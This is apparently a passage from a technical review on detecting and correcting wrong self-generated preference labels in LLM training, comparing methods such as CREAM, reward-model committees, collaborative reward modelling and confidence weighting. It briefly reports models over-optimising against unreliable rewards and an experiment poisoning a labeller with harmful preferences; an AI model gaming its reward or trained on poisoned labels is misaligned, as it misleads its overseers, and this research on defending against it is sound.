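Self-made labels are easier to study on problems with checkable answers, because researchers can compare the labels with the truth. In one common method, the model solves a problem many times and uses its most frequent answer as the label for reinforcement learning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that all such methods it tested first improve and then collapse, and that the model's self-assigned reward keeps rising while its accuracy falls. Within a single problem, training makes the model more likely to give the answer it already preferred.

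*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) comes closest to showing that wrong labels cause the collapse. With majority-vote labels, accuracy on the task rose and then dropped sharply, and the labels had been getting less accurate before the drop. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels, which they could do only because they knew the correct answers.

The size of the training set also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently led to collapse. It attributes this to coupling between problems, where an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. Models that were confident at the start never collapsed, though a stable model can still be confidently wrong.

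SPA may be less exposed, since it makes a single pass over each round's pairs and stops after three rounds. But its prompts are probably coupled too, because a preference for long or confident answers affects nearly all of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, also notes that the dynamics of optimisation alone can make a self-trained model worse, even without a faulty reward.

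### Checking labels against the previous round

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, followed a method close to SPA for longer. Llama-3 sampled five answers to each prompt, ranked them by the same kind of implicit reward that SPA uses, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. The model had no seed preferences, only about 3,400 example answers, so its first labels were probably worse than SPA's. The researchers measured accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers, so a judge's taste for length can't affect the results:

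| Rounds of self-labelling | Without CREAM | With CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Without CREAM, accuracy peaked after one round and then fell by more each round, first by 0.3 points, then 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have seen only a small dip, much like the one in SPA's third round. The weaker Llama-2 got worse immediately, falling from 49.4% to 48.0% and then 40.1%.

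CREAM's remedy is to have the previous round's model rank the five answers as well. The consistency $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then uses the loss

$$C\,\ell(m) + (1-C)\,\ell(-m)$$

This is the same formula as SPA's softened loss, with $1-C$ in place of $\alpha$, but it applies to every pair. If the two models agree on 90% of pairs, every label gets a target of 90%. Measuring the consistency seems to help, since it gave 83.4% after two rounds, compared with 81.3% for a constant chosen by hand.

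Without CREAM, consecutive models agreed on only 39% and then 46% of pairs, less than the 50% expected from random rankings. The labels in that run therefore kept changing from round to round as it collapsed, rather than showing a steady bias towards length. CREAM is well suited to unstable labels, and with it, consistency between the first two self-trained models rose to 92%.

This check cannot detect errors that stay the same from round to round. If a labeller always prefers a confident tone, its rankings agree with the previous round's, $C$ is close to one, and CREAM trains on the wrong labels at nearly full strength. Wang, He and colleagues report that ranking accuracy was at most 70% even with CREAM. If that figure applied to the same answers as the 92% consistency, at least 30% of pairs would be in the wrong order, and at most 8% could have changed order since the previous round. At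 least 22% of pairs would then have been wrong in both rounds, which is nearly three quarters of the errors.

They also tried replacing the previous model in the consistency check with an outside reward model aided by the tasks' correct answers. For Llama-2, this raised accuracy after the first round from 48.8% to 50.2%. For Llama-3, it made almost no difference (81.6% compared with 81.7%).

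## Detectors that do not descend from the labeller

SPA's detector shares the labeller's pretraining and trains on the labeller's labels. A detector that does not descend from the labeller should repeat fewer of its mistakes, though choosing one from another model family gains little by itself. The information available to the detector matters more. The detector could be a model trained on other preference data, a model whose pretraining gave it information the labeller lacks, or a person who can look up the answer.

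### Committees of public reward models

Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*, using a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They applied each method to four datasets: Anthropic-HH (about 161,000 training pairs), UltraFeedback (55,000), HelpSteer2 (9,000) and PKU-SafeRLHF (73,000), which focuses on harmful requests. They then trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data, first on the responses labelled better and then with DPO.

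Eight of the methods combine one of four ways to flag a label with one of two treatments, dropping the pair or flipping the label:

- GPT-4o scores both responses and flags the label if the response labelled worse scores higher.
- Eight models train with DPO on the dataset itself, from different random seeds, and flag the pairs with the smallest average margins.
- Six public reward models vote, and the label counts as suspect only if all six score the other response higher.
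- The same six models vote, but a majority is enough.

The other five methods apply simple rules to the text. One keeps only the 6,000 most complex prompts and ignores which response was labelled better.

A reward model outside the committee scored the trained models' answers, with these averages:

| Who flags the label | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
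| Nobody | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Eight DPO models | Drop | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Eight DPO models | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models | Drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority of the six | Drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
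| Majority of the six | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Nobody (6,000 most complex prompts) | Drop the rest | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Dropping the pairs that a majority of the committee rejects gives the highest average on every dataset. The eight DPO models help much less. They are the closest to SPA's detector, since they learn from the labels they check. On Anthropic-HH, dropping the pairs they flag adds 0.33 points, compared with 1.29 for the committee, even though Yeh and Li report the best of four cutoffs for the DPO models. One would expect this gap if independence from the labels matters. But the committee's members are also strong reward models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so their accuracy could explain much of the difference.

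The committee also did well when GPT-4o judged the answers on 200 prompts per dataset. On Anthropic-HH, the model trained on committee-cleaned data won or tied 70.5% of comparisons with the model trained on the original data. The model trained on GPT-4o-cleaned data won or tied 49%, even though GPT-4o was also the judge and used the same prompt. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current model might do better as a single judge.

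To explain why dropping flagged pairs works better than flipping their labels, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses were often generic or made up, so neither deserved to be labelled the better one. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping made them wrong.

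Their explanation for the committee's advantage over GPT-4o is less convincing. In many pairs on which the two disagreed, both responses were harmful. GPT-4o had to pick one, so about half the time it agreed with the label and kept the pair. The committee's votes were mixed, which Yeh and Li say made it more likely to drop the pair. But if six models vote at random, at least four reject the label 34% of the time, while a single judge choosing at random rejects it 50% of the time. The explanation works if a three-three tie also counts as a rejection, which raises the committee's figure to 66%, but the stated rule requires more than half the votes.

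On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping only the pairs that all six models reject lowers the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while dropping every pair that the majority rejects raises it to 8.48. This is hard to explain, because the majority's rejections include all the unanimous ones plus less clear cases. Two other reward models used as scorers show the same pattern, so the choice of scorer isn't the cause. Some of these differences may come from the training runs rather than from how many wrong labels each method removed.

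Higher rewards also don't show that the committee found wrong labels. Keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts involves no judgement about labels, yet it produces over half of the committee's gain on Anthropic-HH. None of the 13 methods drops pairs at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training on fewer pairs. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they couldn't measure recall or the rate of false alarms, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong.

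Dropping the pairs the committee rejected raised the average reward on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF with each of five base models, but on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 it did so in only five of ten cases. For Mistral-7B, the base of SPA's main experiments, the reward on UltraFeedback fell slightly, from 3.00 to 2.94. GPT-4 wrote UltraFeedback's labels, so there may have been fewer errors for the committee to find. The method also improved results with robust DPO on all four datasets, which suggests that the robust loss alone hadn't dealt with all the unreliable pairs.

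For a dataset the size of Anthropic-HH, the committee takes less than six hours on four H200 GPUs, and GPT-4o costs about $350. Neither is a serious obstacle for a developer who can afford to train the model. But PrefCleanBench covers labels from people and GPT-4, so it doesn't show how well a committee would find errors in a model's labels for its own answers.

### Two reward models that filter for each other

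A second detector can be trained on the same dataset as the first. *Two Minds Better Than One* proposes Collaborative Reward Modeling, in which two reward models learn from the same labels and, as in co-teaching, each trains on the pairs the other selects. Each model selects the pairs it is most confident about, and the fraction it selects is one minus the estimated noise rate. The method also orders pairs from easy to hard, which keeps one model from learning so much faster that the other can't usefully check its selections.

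The researchers trained three-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic-HH and measured how many test pairs they ranked correctly:

| Labels flipped at random | Anthropic-HH test, ordinary | Anthropic-HH test, collaborative | RewardBench, ordinary | RewardBench, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 74.4% |

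The gain on RewardBench is about ten points at every noise level, even with no added flips, so much of it must come from filtering the original data. That filtering may remove existing errors or hard pairs. On the Anthropic-HH test, the gain shrinks to about one point when 40% of labels are flipped, although a noise filter should be most useful at that level.

The method also works with implicit rewards. When 40% of labels were flipped, models trained with ordinary DPO beat reference answers on helpfulness prompts 70% of the time, compared with 80% for two DPO models that filtered data for each other. Having each reward model filter its own data worked less well than the full method, so filtering with a second model helps somewhat.

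This independence is limited, however. If the labels consistently favor a confident tone, both models will learn to favor it and will pass the wrong labels on to each other. The experiments used randomly flipped labels, so they don't test that case. SPA could use the same exchange by training a second seven-billion-parameter model, but both copies would still learn from one labeller.

### Larger models under weak supervision

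A larger model can have knowledge that the labeller lacks. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained large models on labels from smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The large models often became more accurate than the smaller ones, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, extended this from classification to writing. A small model wrote answers to mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions, and a larger model trained on them. The larger model did better than the small one on every task, but not as well as when it trained on correct answers.

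They then tried to improve the larger model with DPO, using the small model to compare its answers. This gave little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak, DPO over-optimised against the unreliable comparisons. A strong penalty kept the model from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes in its example answers. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons relied on the correct answers.

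Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to correct the examples instead:

1. Split the example answers into two halves, and train one copy of the larger model on each half.
2. Have each copy answer the prompts from the half it did not train on.
3. Have the small model compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace an existing answer if the small model prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the comparisons in which it is most confident.
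5. Train a fresh model on the refined dataset, and repeat.

Splitting the data ensures that no copy has memorized the answer it might replace. Each round also starts from the pretrained model, so the weights don't carry over mistakes from earlier rounds, as they can in SPA.

The method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. On mathematics, the gains were larger with a 70-billion-parameter model than with a 7-billion-parameter one. When the researchers skipped the comparisons and replaced 15% of the answers per round unchecked, the results got worse, even though the larger model's answers to new prompts were more accurate on average than the examples. Ye and colleagues suspect model collapse, the deterioration that can follow when models train on their own unfiltered output.

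A study with people gave similar results. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. For more than 20% of prompts, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. For example, one worker explained the machine learning method "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and another chose the model's correct explanation. Label refinement kept improving the model over two rounds, while DPO with a weak pull improved it quickly and then levelled off.

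This is good evidence that a larger model's knowledge can correct its supervisor's mistakes. But the method replaces example answers rather than preference labels, and SPA has no larger model.

### Selecting by the labeller's own confidence

It may not always be necessary to find a better judge than the labeller. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used very small labellers, with 125 million or 500 million parameters. Each one was an explicit reward model trained on 30% of a dataset's human labels, and it then labelled the remaining 70%. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of its starting model. These are averages over Anthropic-HH and its two halves, helpfulness and harmlessness:

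| Labels used for training | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for all pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Small labeller, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Small labeller, most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Small labeller, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

The labellers agreed with human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. Training on their most confident labels nevertheless worked better than training on all the human labels. The best share to keep varies between datasets, so the final method, confidence-weighted preference optimization, keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by

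$$C = 2\,\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 1$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the labeller's scores for the responses that it labelled better and worse. A label with 55% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one with 90% confidence gets 0.8. With human labels for 20% of Anthropic-HH, the method scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary DPO on all the human labels. That difference is too small to mean much, because these are single runs and scores varied by several points between parts of the test set.

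Selection works if confident labels are right more often than the rest. Suppose a labeller is right on 65% of 10,000 pairs, and on 80% of the 3,000 it is most confident about. By the earlier rough measure, all 10,000 labels are worth 900 clean ones, and the 3,000 are worth 1,080. Selection also removes pairs that a model can't learn from, such as one with a confidence of 0.03 in which both responses were "You're welcome."

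For these datasets, then, a developer can improve the training data without a detector stronger than the labeller. Increasing the labeller's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised average agreement with human labels only from 62.5% to 65.7%. SPA already computes the labeller's confidence but doesn't use it in training. Under the weighting above, labels with 51% and 99% confidence would get weights of 0.02 and 0.98. This change would be easy to test, but SPA's confidence comes from implicit rewards, and when Afzali and colleagues trained their small labellers with DPO and used the models' response probabilities to choose between answers, agreement with human labels was only 51% to 57%.

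A labeller's confidence can't expose mistakes it makes with high confidence. In one experiment, researchers deliberately added harmful preferences to the human labels used to train the labeller. As the share of these labels rose from 5% to 20%, the final model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with confidence weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it. Weighting reduced the damage at 20% but didn't prevent it.

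The limitation most relevant to SPA appeared when the small labeller judged fresh answers from the model in training. On Anthropic-HH, a three-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 55.1% with confidence weighting and 56.3% without it. Replacing the labeller with a ready-made reward model of about the same size gave 85.3%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the corresponding figures were 46.2%, 44.1% and 66.9%. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to the fresh answers differing from those the labeller had learned from. The labeller's confidence seems to have become nearly useless along with its labels, since weighting by it hardly changed the results. SPA's labeller also judges fresh answers in every round, but unlike this one it keeps training on them.

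### Whether an outside reward model drifts out of range

The same difference between old and new answers is the main argument for SPA. Kim and colleagues used it to explain why SPA's labels gave better results than labels from PairRM, which stays fixed while the answers change. SPA's lead was small after the first round and much larger after the second, as expected if their explanation is right.

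SPA's lead depends heavily on the measure. After three rounds, its win rate was 21.13%, against 9.46% for training with PairRM's labels. Correcting for length shrinks the lead from 11.7 points to 3.5, and on MT-Bench the model trained with PairRM's labels scored slightly higher, at 6.98 to 6.94. PairRM's training data included UltraFeedback, so PairRM had probably been trained on SPA's prompts, and any drift must have come from the responses.

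Kim and colleagues also partly tested the drift explanation. They trained a version of the model to judge in words which of two answers was better, and compared a fixed judge with one that started from the previous round's model. Updating the judge raised the second-round win rate from 8.46% to 10.09%, but raised the length-corrected rate only from 9.49% to 9.74%. If staying up to date were the main reason for SPA's success, one would expect a larger gain, though a judge that answers in words may respond differently to updating than an implicit reward does.

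The ready-made reward model's 85.3% in the fresh-answer test is also evidence against the idea that a fixed model soon becomes unreliable, as are Lin and colleagues' results with explicit reward models. Drift is probably a real risk, but how soon it matters seems to depend on the reward model's training data and how much the answers change.

PairRM could be a useful detector even if it is a worse labeller than SPA, since a detector doesn't have to be the more accurate model if disputed pairs are simply dropped. Kim and colleagues tested PairRM only as a replacement for the labeller, so their results don't show whether it would find SPA's wrong labels better than extrapolation does.

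### Trusted human labels

A small set of labels that people have carefully checked is the only test that doesn't rely on another model's judgement. Yeh and Li call for a benchmark with partly verified labels, which would let researchers measure a cleaning method's accuracy directly.

A developer could estimate a detector's precision and recall for a single round of training by having people check samples of its flagged and unflagged labels. Suppose the detector flags 800 of 8,000 labels. People check 100 flagged labels and find 60 wrong, then check 100 unflagged ones and find 25 wrong. Precision is about 60%, so the detector has caught roughly 480 errors. It has missed about 1,800 among the 7,200 unflagged labels, which makes recall 21%. This estimate is rough because 25 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate between 17% and 33%, and that range alone puts recall between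 17% and 28%. Most of the checking effort should therefore go to the unflagged labels, where a small change in the error rate changes the number of missed errors by hundreds.

People make mistakes too. *Two Minds Better Than One* cites reports from Anthropic and NVIDIA that annotators are consistent with one another only 60% to 70% of the time. If checkers give the wrong verdict at random with probability $e$, and call a share $q$ of labels wrong, the true share is

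$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

With $e = 10\%$, correcting for the checkers' mistakes raises the estimated share of flagged labels that are wrong from 60% to 62.5%, and lowers the share for unflagged labels from 25% to 19%. Estimated recall rises from 21% to 27%. Careless checking can therefore make a detector look worse than it is, because most unflagged labels are right and checkers who make random mistakes will call some of them wrong.

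Having several people check each pair reduces this problem. If each person is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The checkers should also be able to rate the two responses equally good or equally bad, so they don't have to invent an error.

The sample has to come from the current round's answers, because checks on the seed data wouldn't reveal the kind of failure the small labeller showed on fresh responses, and the mix of errors changes as training continues. Checking 200 pairs in each of SPA's three rounds, with three people per pair, takes 1,800 judgements. That is 30 hours of work at one minute each, the most Ye and colleagues allowed for a comparison. They chose that limit to make the labels unreliable, so careful checking would take longer. At five minutes each, the total is 150 hours, still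 far less than labelling all 58,000 pairs by hand.

Trusted labels can improve a detector as well as test it. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, a few dozen were enough to train a surrogate that found randomly flipped labels. A developer should keep the labels used for training separate from those used for testing, because a detector will look better than it is on pairs it was trained on.

People can share a model's bias toward long or confident answers, so their judgments are most independent of the model's when they don't have to rely on taste. Someone checking the Larry Page pair can look up where he studied, and the result doesn't depend on which biography sounds better. For the necklace question there is nothing to look up, so checkers can only report which answer they prefer.
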